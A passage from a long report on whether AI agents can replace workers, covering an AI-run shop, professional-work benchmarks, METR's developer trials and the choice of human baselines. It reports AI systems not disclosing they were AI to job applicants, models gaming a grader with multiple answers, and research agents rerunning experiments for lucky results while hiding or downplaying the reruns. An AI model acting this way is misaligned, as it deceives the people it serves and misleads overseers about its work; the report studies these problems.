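Luna also made hiring decisions with much less human help than the AI interviewer in the Philippines. It offered some applicants jobs after one phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, and did not always tell them it was an AI. One unreliable worker in such a small team proves little about Luna's judgment, since human managers make bad hires too.

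The people around Luna did more than carry out its instructions. Andon Labs helped with permits and formally employed the staff, and the shop workers dealt with customers in person. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty had no authority to take their money. The Next Web reports that the purchase took about two weeks of emails and that the mugs arrived broken. A shop worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that his manager was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

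Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in about five months. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson blames Luna's leniency and poor business sense. But some of that money presumably bought stock and fittings, and new shops often lose money under human managers too. Petersson also thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. That is plausible, but Andon Labs had no human-managed shop for comparison.

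The worker was dismissed for lateness and no AI took over the work, so the dismissal was not displacement. The job Luna could have displaced was the shop manager's, and several people at Andon Labs were doing parts of it.

### Which function is closest to full replacement

Ranked by the strength of the evidence that AI can replace the people who do the work, the four functions come out in this order:

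1. **Customer support.** AI handles complete conversations with real customers on a large scale, and companies have reported running support with fewer people. The evidence supports replacing many support workers, but not a whole department, and Commonwealth Bank's reversal shows that a company can misjudge even a cut of 45.
2. **Recruitment.** AI replaced human interviewers at a working company and the results held up after the applicants started work. People still made every hiring decision, and Jabarian and Henkel did not measure whether any recruiter lost a job.
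3. **Persuasion.** AI conducted the whole conversation and clearly beat professionals, but with paid volunteers, in text and for very small sums. A charity that replaced its canvassers on this evidence would be guessing about nearly everything outside the chat window.
4. **Management.** The evidence is one shop, and it mostly counts against replacement. Luna needed people to remind it of its own rules.

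Ranking the studies by quality would give a different order. The experiments on job interviews and donations used random assignment and measured outcomes, while the case for replacing support workers relies heavily on what chief executives have told investors and interviewers.

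## Software, law, finance and research

Developers, lawyers, bankers and researchers mostly produce code, documents and analyses, so tests can cover more of their work than of a shop manager's. AI agents have improved quickly at the parts that tests cover. On one set of tasks from law, banking and consulting, the best agent's score rose from 24% in January 2026 to 84% in the autumn, although changes to the test make the two figures hard to compare. On longer finance and healthcare work that starts with a brief request, the best agent fully succeeds about a quarter of the time. When researchers asked agents to invent a new way of training AI, the results fell far short of a recent method developed by people.

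### Software

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but its share of the code is a poor measure of how much of a developer's job it does. Suppose a developer spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' changes and finding bugs. If AI writes all her code instantly, she can do about 1.7 times as much work (1/0.6). If she spends half of the time saved reading the AI's code, the figure falls to 1.25 (1/0.8), even though AI still writes all the code.

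METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is a very large effect, but if AI did 90% of the staff's work and left them only 10%, progress could be ten times as fast.

The best-known experiment on AI and developers is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to choose a total of 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

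METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results, in which a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

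Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI making no difference. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the experiment.

An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI and two that take twenty. AI saves 5% of the time on the eight short tasks and 90% on the two long ones. If she submits only the short ones, the experiment records a saving of 5%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

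METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping. AI could make work less tiring without making it faster. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

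Surveys have the same problem. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People may report a larger gain in speed than in value because they use AI for extra work that isn't worth much. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The survey and the trial measured different things, but the contrast is a reason to discount the survey's figures. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

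Epoch AI has tried to measure output without relying on developers' impressions. It examined changes people made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, although a contributor might submit several days' work at once. The estimates also leave out the work of deciding what to change.

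All of this evidence concerns people working with AI, and the METR trials compare the same developers with and without it. A company that wants to replace a developer needs to know what an agent can do alone on the company's projects. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks that OpenAI employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original test, which are easier to check.

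The gap may be very large. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, for an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model that appears able to do a 33-hour task would manage only a one-hour task at the company. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which converts models' scores on a general capability index into task lengths.

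### Law, banking and consulting

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 480 tasks, divided equally among corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. The researchers work for Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI. To create the tasks, teams of experienced professionals spent five to ten days acting out each project, with one of them playing the client. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. They then wrote tasks that required an agent to use the project's files. Each project had 166 files on average.

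In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of annual accounts. If it opens the wrong file, it will get the answer wrong. An AI grader marks each answer against a rubric with an average of four requirements, and the agent passes only if its answer meets every one. In a check of the grader, its marks matched experts' marks on 98.5% of requirements.

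Vidgen and colleagues tested AI agents on banking, legal and consulting tasks, running every task eight times. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, passing 24.0% of attempts. The best agent in each field passed 27.3% of the banking tasks, 25.9% of the legal tasks and 22.7% of the consulting tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once, but no agent passed more than 13.4% of tasks in all eight runs.

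By the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. However, Mercor had revised the test in September. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer, because the grader checked only whether the right answer was among them. A banker who sends a client two valuations, one based on the mean and one on the median, without choosing between them hasn't finished the job. The new grader gives zero to responses that offer several answers in this way, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 points.

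Mercor also cut the test to 240 tasks and added missing details to the project files, such as which of two methods a firm normally uses. Bennett and colleagues say that these clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the increase from 24% to 84% reflects both better models and a clearer test. Scores on the revised version are cleaner evidence of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6% in September, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later reported 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, plus or minus 4.3 points.

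Reliability has improved too. On the revised test, GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, the highest rate of any model in September.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives scores by job from shortly before the revision. GPT-6 Astra led in law with 67.9% and in consulting with 67.3%, while Fable 5.1 led in banking with 55.7%. These scores probably measure something different from the January ones, in which banking was the agents' best field rather than their worst. Mercor ranks models on that page by the average share of requirements they meet, whereas the January scores count only tasks where the agent met every requirement. Banking tasks have about three requirements each and the others nearly five, so meeting all of them is easier in banking.

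Mercor hasn't published a score for people. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who hadn't seen the tasks before do 96 of them from scratch, which took 1.37 hours each on average. They did this to check that the tasks were possible and the rubrics fair, and found minor problems with 10% of the tasks. But they don't report how often the experts met every requirement, so we can't tell whether an agent that passes 84% of the legal tasks is better or worse than a lawyer.

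Developers may also have trained their models on similar work. Mercor has published the tasks with reference answers, and it sells AI companies collections of tasks made by the same network of experts. A firm's own files would be a better test because no model has been trained on them.

The test covers only core work, which takes up less than half of these professionals' week. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 lawyers, consultants and financial analysts and found that they spent 47% of their time on core work. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time, some of which AI could also reduce. Even within core work, the test is weighted towards short answers. Only 20 of the 160 legal tasks in the original test ended in a document or other file, and in January the leading agents scored about five to seven points lower on tasks that required one.

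### Finance and healthcare administration

A colleague's request is often shorter and vaguer than a test question, and it sometimes contains a mistake. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the data company Surge AI, presents a test built around such requests, with 80 finance tasks and 50 healthcare tasks. The healthcare tasks include appeals against insurers' refusals to pay, privacy audits and decisions about whether to discharge a patient.

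The requests average 81 words in finance and 49 in healthcare, compared with 337 in GDPval. The agent has to work out what is needed from about 20 to 26 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated that each would take an average of 16.6 hours in finance and 13.6 in healthcare.

In one finance task, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked whether anything should stop a fund's administrators from sending a new client its first reports. An employee had typed in share prices from screenshots and entered a price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appeared as $26 million. The agent found two smaller pricing problems, totaling $132,000, and recommended delaying the reports. But it missed the $25.7 million error and stated that it had found no other reason for delay. A manager who relied on this advice would have fixed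 the two small problems and sent the reports with the much larger error still in them.

In a healthcare task, a clinician diagnoses a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness, plans to discharge them, and asks GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the lab results. The patient's notes mention neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible vascular cause, but decided that it shouldn't question the diagnosis "unless necessary" and supported the discharge.

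Claude Opus 5.5 did best, fully meeting the rubric in 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median pass rate across the 30 model configurations was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. The grader was an older Claude model, which might favour Claude's work.

These scores are low partly because the rubrics are long. Opus 5.5 passed 73.5% of attempts on the revised APEX-Agents, where it had to meet about four requirements per task. That is roughly the pass rate it would get with an independent 92.6% chance of meeting each requirement. With the same chance, it would pass only about 1% of attempts at a typical DAYJOB finance task, which has 57 requirements. It actually passed 23.9%, so the number of requirements more than explains the difference between the two tests.

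People might also do badly. A finance professional who met each of 57 requirements 98% of the time would pass less than a third of the tasks. Finley and colleagues have no human pass rate, and their time estimates come from the people who wrote the tasks, so we can't tell from DAYJOB whether Opus 5.5 is worse than the staff it might replace.

Many failed attempts came close to passing. Opus 5.5 met at least 90% of the requirements in 62.4% of healthcare attempts and 58.3% of finance attempts. But DAYJOB gives every requirement the same weight, so an agent can meet 95% of them and still miss the most important one.

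Opus 5.5 cost only $7.10 per healthcare attempt and $11.47 per finance attempt, but finding the failed attempts takes a reviewer's time. By the same calculation as for the bank reconciliation, using it saves time in healthcare only if checking an attempt takes less than 0.247 × 13.6, or about 3.4 hours. In finance, the limit is about 4 hours. A reviewer could easily spend that long tracing every price to its source, although correcting a near miss would take less time than starting again.

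The agents also couldn't ask what the sender meant, as an employee who received a twelve-word request probably would.

### Research

The gap between AI's best and worst results is widest in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a new method of training AI models. The agent comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs experiments and decides what to try next. Epoch compares the result with a method from a recent paper that the agent hasn't seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

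Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips, worth thousands of dollars. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Most of Sol's idea also seems to have come from existing work.

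Both models exaggerated their results. They ran nearly identical experiments over and over, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. For example, if a method's measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat its true score by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way to "fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A research manager would have to repeat much of the analysis before believing either model's results.

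Epoch set a demanding human comparison by choosing a method that had already worked. The method's inventors may have had several failed ideas first, and most human researchers would probably not match it with the same budget and one attempt. But lack of ideas wasn't the agents' only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and seemed to remember the paper, did not fully solve the task either. Fable 5.1 tried to build the published method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

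*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, also found that agents were better at carrying out research than directing it. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors already knew their own answers, which may have made them harder to satisfy.

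Mathematics is different because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude could make any number of failed attempts, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however often it is submitted.

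### What makes a task suitable for AI

The difference between these results suggests that a numerical score isn't enough to make work checkable. InnovationEval has a score, but an agent can improve it by luck, and each experiment is expensive. A proof checker costs little to run, and an agent can't pass it by luck. Most software falls between the two, because a program can pass all its tests and still have a fault.

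When work can be checked cheaply and reliably, developers can train models on it by rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America notes that much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from this method. An agent can also find its own mistakes and try again. The employer spends less on review, so even an agent that often fails can be worth using.

Agents also do better when the information they need is written down where they will look for it. In the revised APEX-Agents, some of the information they needed was in emails and chats. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched these on only about 15% of attempts, although their instructions said they might find useful information there. When Kimi K3 did search, its pass rate was nearly 30 points higher. Fable 5.1 searched much more often, with a benefit of about 24 points. An employer could get some of this improvement without a better model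 by writing down the firm's conventions and telling the agent where to find them. That is much harder for knowledge nobody has recorded, such as which customers always pay late.

The last feature is how far someone else has already defined the question. Mathematicians chose the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long before AI existed. In the fund and Bell's palsy tasks, the agent had to notice that the request rested on a mistake, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered the question as asked. An assistant who does what she is told can be very useful, but an employer who replaces her with an agent still needs someone to give it instructions.

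Agents are also getting better at open-ended AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests with more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI in one task, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

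## Which worker the AI is compared with

Some tests of professional work have no human score, and the others compare AI with very different kinds of workers. The choice matters a great deal because, by a simple calculation, an AI that wins half its contests with an expert would beat a typical worker about three times in four. But many tests use outside contractors, who may do worse than a company's own staff, and the person an employer would otherwise hire may well use AI too.

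### Six human baselines

The owner of the wholesaler could compare an agent with at least six kinds of worker:

| Human baseline | What the comparison can show | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Top expert | Whether AI can do what almost nobody else can | The persuasion experiments with champion debaters |
| Experienced professional | Whether AI could stand in for a good specialist | GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons |
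| Typical worker | Whether AI does the task better than half the people paid to do it | Roughly, the job interview experiment in the Philippines |
| Least productive worker the firm keeps | Whether AI meets the lowest standard the firm now pays for | None of the main tests |
| Crowd worker | Whether people without special training can do the task | Tests that recruit people on websites such as Prolific |
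| The same worker using AI | Whether a person still improves on what AI does alone | A few recent tests |

The main tests of professional work use experienced professionals as the human baseline. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues looked for professionals with long experience and a record of promotion and management responsibility. For its time horizons, METR times skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but METR (2026) notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster.

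None of these tests compares AI with the least productive worker a firm keeps, although that comparison may be the most useful one for predicting job cuts. A manager who has to cut one of four accounts assistants would probably start with the weakest. The company has also shown that it accepts her standard of work by continuing to employ her. But she may be worth keeping for other reasons, such as being the only assistant who gets on with a difficult supplier, so an agent that reconciles accounts better than she does could still be a poor replacement.

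Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheap and quick to recruit, but an AI that beats them at a legal question may still be much worse than a lawyer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) addresses this by using three human baselines, comparing AI models' answers with those of lawyers, law students and about 500 lay people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

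### How widely workers differ

The choice of worker affects the comparison because some workers are better than others at the same job. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated that the standard deviation of employees' output within a job was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in the most complex jobs. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

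In a simple job, a worker one standard deviation above the average produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below it, and in a complex job nearly three times as much. Hunter and colleagues adjusted their figures for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences between people, and for the fact that companies don't employ everyone who might do the job, which hides some of the differences.

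These percentages don't show whether workers' performance follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argue in *The Best and the Rest* that it doesn't. They examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law, in which a few people perform far better than everyone else, fitted 186 of the samples better than a bell curve did.

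Among researchers, for example, the top 5% produced 26% of the output, measured by articles in leading journals. A researcher at the 99.86th percentile, a level that about one in 700 reach, had published 25 more articles than the median researcher. A bell curve based on the middle of the distribution would have predicted a gap of only 6.

Their main critics, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), argue in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that such extreme results often come from how researchers measure performance. They say a good measure must include the full range of performers, cover a fixed period and compare people in similar jobs, among other conditions. They found that a bell curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting these conditions.

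The critics' objection to the data on researchers is strong, because O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only people who had published at least one article in a leading journal, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed. But O'Boyle and Aguinis had a good reason to avoid the obvious alternative, supervisors' ratings. Companies sometimes tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, and those ratings will then follow one regardless of how people actually perform.

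Aguinis later moved away from the power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, compared how well seven kinds of curve fit 229 samples, including bank tellers, call centre employees and grocery checkers. In 75% of the samples, the most likely pattern was an exponential tail, which has more high performers than a bell curve but fewer extreme ones than a power law.

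The top tenth of workers would produce a very different share of all output under each of the three patterns. They would produce 99.5% in one power law that Joo and colleagues use as an illustration, 33% in a simple exponential distribution, and 18% in a bell curve with the 48% standard deviation that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs.

A test such as GDPval comes closer to the critics' conditions than a count of career achievements does, because everyone works on a defined task and nobody benefits from a reputation built over ten years. A bell curve is therefore a reasonable first guess for the quality of single deliverables. Where output is skewed, an AI that only matches the mean can still outdo most workers. Nearly two-thirds of O'Boyle and Aguinis's researchers, for example, fell below the mean.

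### What a draw with an expert implies about a typical worker

Suppose that workers' average quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the typical worker's average is 0. The expert's average is 1, which is better than about 84% of workers. Quality also varies from one piece of work to the next, so suppose that each person's or AI's pieces vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.

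If the AI wins half its contests with the expert, its average must also be 1. Its work is then better than the typical worker's by 1 on average. Because both pieces vary, the standard deviation of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The AI wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 76%,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

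If the opponent is a worker drawn at random, the worker's own average varies as well, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to √3, or about 1.73. The AI then wins with probability

Φ(1/√3) = Φ(0.58) ≈ 72%.

The rate is lower than 76% because drawing an unusually good worker reduces the AI's wins more than drawing an unusually bad one increases them.

The same method works for other results. The table also includes a weak worker, who is better than only 10% of colleagues and so has an average of −1.28.

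| AI's win rate against the expert | Against a typical worker | Against a randomly drawn worker | Against a weak worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 23% | 50% |
| 38.8% (GPT-5 on GDPval) | 66% | 63% | 91% |
| 50% | 76% | 72% | 95% |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5 on GDPval) | 96% | 92% | Over 99% |

GPT-5 lost most of its contests with GDPval's experts, but on these assumptions it would have beaten a typical worker about two-thirds of the time. An AI that beat the expert only once in twenty attempts would already match the weak worker. A company that waits for AI to equal experts before expecting any effect on its staff could be years late. (GDPval's rates include ties, so the rows for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are a little too high.)

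The reliability of these figures depends mainly on two guesses. If experts are only half a standard deviation better than the typical worker, an AI that ties with experts beats the typical worker 64% of the time, down from 76%. The rate also falls to 64% if the quality of individual pieces of work varies twice as much, because chance then determines more of the results. Disagreement between judges, which was common in GDPval, has the same effect.

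An expert's advantage may also depend on the task. Long experience could help an accountant a lot in recognising fraud but hardly at all in laying out a spreadsheet. Managers may even be out of practice at making spreadsheets. But if O'Boyle and Aguinis are right about stars and a test happens to recruit some, its experts could outperform a typical worker by much more than one standard deviation.

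The assumption about the AI's own work is the weakest. An AI that was superb at half the tasks and useless at the other half would beat an expert half the time, but it would also beat a typical worker, or almost anyone else, only half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on CoworkerBench were similarly uneven, though less extreme. An employer therefore needs to know which tasks the AI loses before using its record against experts to predict how it would compare with the staff.

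### When contractors are a weak baseline

Skilled people can do badly when they don't know the company. METR compared AI models, outside contractors and the project's regular maintainers on some problems from one of its own software projects. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* reports that the maintainers were five to eighteen times as fast as the contractors. The models' results agreed with METR's main findings only when the contractors were the baseline.

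A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take an employee 27 to 96 minutes. METR's experiment was small and involved only software, where finding the right part of an unfamiliar program can take hours. But the wholesaler has the same problem on a smaller scale. An outside bookkeeper might spend a morning tracing a payment that the accounts assistant recognises immediately, because the customer always pays from his brother's account.

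Contractors may also have less reason to try hard than someone whose job depends on the result. Lay participants in *Generative Gap Filling* earned the equivalent of about $12 an hour, and those who answered correctly entered a raffle for two $100 gift cards. Spread over 500 people, the gift cards were worth 40 cents per person. The charity canvassers who competed with Claude had much better incentives.

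These objections apply less to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, the professional who wrote a task also produced the human deliverable, and so understood the assignment as well as anyone could. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had a reason to do good work, because they were working for real clients who could refuse to hire them again.

Testers can also make people look too good. METR calculates how long a task takes people from successful attempts only, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, reports that including the failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The tasks were harder for people than METR's times suggest, so models that complete them have achieved more.

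ErnestScribbler also estimated that if METR's human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the models' time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes for the horizons to double hardly changes in any version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a model can match a particular employee.

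Whether a test understates or overstates AI's threat to ordinary workers probably depends on how much local knowledge the job requires. Almost any competent outsider is a fair substitute for an employee when the task is a self-contained document such as a market summary, and comparing the AI with an expert makes it look less threatening than it is. But a contractor can't easily replace an assistant who has handled the same suppliers for six years, and an AI that beats the contractor may still be much worse at the job than she is.

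### Small samples and hidden AI use

Many human baselines include too few people, or are reported too incompletely, to support a precise comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviews reports on 101 tests of AI models that work with images. Only 49 of the tests included a human baseline, and the time people had was stated for only one of those. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there is no human baseline.

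Cost is a major reason for small samples. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's researchers wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on human attempts, or nearly $900 for each of the roughly 170 tasks in the original test. Even so, according to METR, few people attempted each task, and METR had only estimates of how long a person would need for most of the longer ones. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks estimated to take people far longer.

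With so few people, even the choice of average changes the human time. If one person finishes a task in an hour and another takes four hours, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which is 2 hours in this example. METR says the ordinary average would make human times about 25% longer across its tasks.

The calculation about experts and typical workers shows roughly how much luck affects the baseline. If testers draw two workers at random and each makes one attempt at a task, the average quality of the two attempts has a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the gap between the expert and the typical worker. Using many tasks reduces the problem, but if the same two people do all of them, the baseline will still depend heavily on who they are.

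Testers can also raise the human score by choosing which tasks to keep. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a test of simple problems that people should be able to solve with pen and paper. Four people tried each of 315 candidate problems and got 80.3% right. The researchers then dropped every problem that fewer than three of the four had solved, and narrowed the set further. On the remaining 136 problems, people scored 90.8%.

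The increase came from dropping the problems that two or more of the four people missed, and some of it may be luck. If every problem were equally hard and each person had an 80% chance of solving it, dropping those problems would still raise the score to 87.5%, because the remaining problems would be the ones where the four happened to do well. New participants would probably score less than 90.8%. The selection makes sense for testing whether AI fails at things people find easy, but the result doesn't measure how reliable people are.

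A different problem is that people in the baseline may secretly use AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of the studies they had completed. About 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of the group's 712,930 submissions. Just 5% of the workers made 64% of those AI-assisted submissions.

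That is reassuring for short online surveys but less so for tests of professional work, because Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies. They included only submissions that took two hours or less, and could not see whether people had used AI services other than ChatGPT. Workers also had little reason to fear losing pay for breaking the rules. Of the submissions in which they had visibly used ChatGPT against the instructions, 60 had a recorded payment decision, and researchers approved and paid for all of them.

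The share of online participants who use AI varies widely between recruitment websites. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Its checks flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using AI. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

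When workers hide their AI use, comparisons make AI and people look more alike than they are. Suppose an AI beats unaided workers 76% of the time and its own work 50% of the time. If 1% of the supposedly human work came from AI, the measured win rate would still be about 76%. If 83.7% did, the rate would fall to 54%, and readers would wrongly conclude that the AI was hardly better than people.

When human participants use AI, researchers usually catch only the careless ones. For *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original AI models' writing is, the researchers excluded two human responses because their formatting and unusual subheadings suggested the use of a language model. They would probably have missed AI-written text pasted in without formatting. The reviewers who removed OpenAI's contractors for using AI relied on similar clues.

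### Workers who already use AI

Including people who use AI makes a baseline for unaided work inaccurate, but an employer's alternative to an AI agent may be a worker who uses AI. If a wholesaler's assistant already has an AI tool that matches payments to invoices, the tool has saved the time she used to spend matching them, and replacing her with an agent won't save it again. The company has to decide whether what she adds to the AI's work is worth her salary.

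Comparing the AI with a worker who uses it can reverse the result. Suppose the AI that beats a typical worker 76% of the time raises her average from 0 to 1.5 when she uses it. The AI's own average is still 1, so working alone it would beat her only 36% of the time. If she just forwards the AI's output, her average is 1, each wins half the time, and the employer gains nothing by paying her. She can also make the work worse by overruling the AI when it is right.

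*AppSci-Bench* (2026) is one of the few tests with a baseline like this. Its tasks involve building AI agents for a business, and two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could question a simulated business user and get help from Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared each person's result with the average of three successful attempts by an Opus 4.8 agent working without human help.

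On most tasks, the agent did worse than the stronger of the two people working with AI, but this comparison favours the people. If the agent and the people were equally good, the better of two human attempts would still beat the agent's average about 75% of the time. However, the comparison also leaves out the agent's unsuccessful attempts, which favours the agent. *AppSci-Bench* concludes that neither side is consistently ahead, so on this evidence the people added little on average to what the model could do alone.

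In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue for many more tests of people and AI working together, called centaur evaluations, and for shifting the focus of AI development from automation to collaboration. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, likewise criticise the usual focus on whether AI alone can outperform people. An employer considering job cuts still needs to test AI alone, but also needs to test it with a worker to find out how much performance would be lost without that worker.

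Such results go out of date quickly because assisted workers improve when the AI does, so an agent that beats them now may lose once they have newer tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight.

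AI can also make the employer's choice of worker matter less. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. Part of the gap remained because the better-educated participants used the tool somewhat more effectively. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern among support workers, with novices gaining by far the most.

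AI assistance doesn't always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) sets out the opposing prediction, that workers who already have an advantage will make better use of AI and pull further ahead. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) cites *When GenAI increases inequality*, a study of a university debating competition, and another study on AI's uneven effects on entrepreneurs. One possible explanation is that AI helps weaker workers most when it can supply the right answer, as in much of customer support. An entrepreneur who asks for advice has to judge which of several plausible suggestions to follow.

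Where AI does narrow the gap, an experienced employee's main competitor may be a less experienced one. The wholesaler could replace a senior bookkeeper with a junior who uses AI and costs half as much, even if no agent could do the senior bookkeeper's job alone. But the junior might learn less from the work. In the experiment on education, people who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task, but those who also stayed engaged with the work did substantially better on a follow-up.

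## Whether conditions and judging are fair

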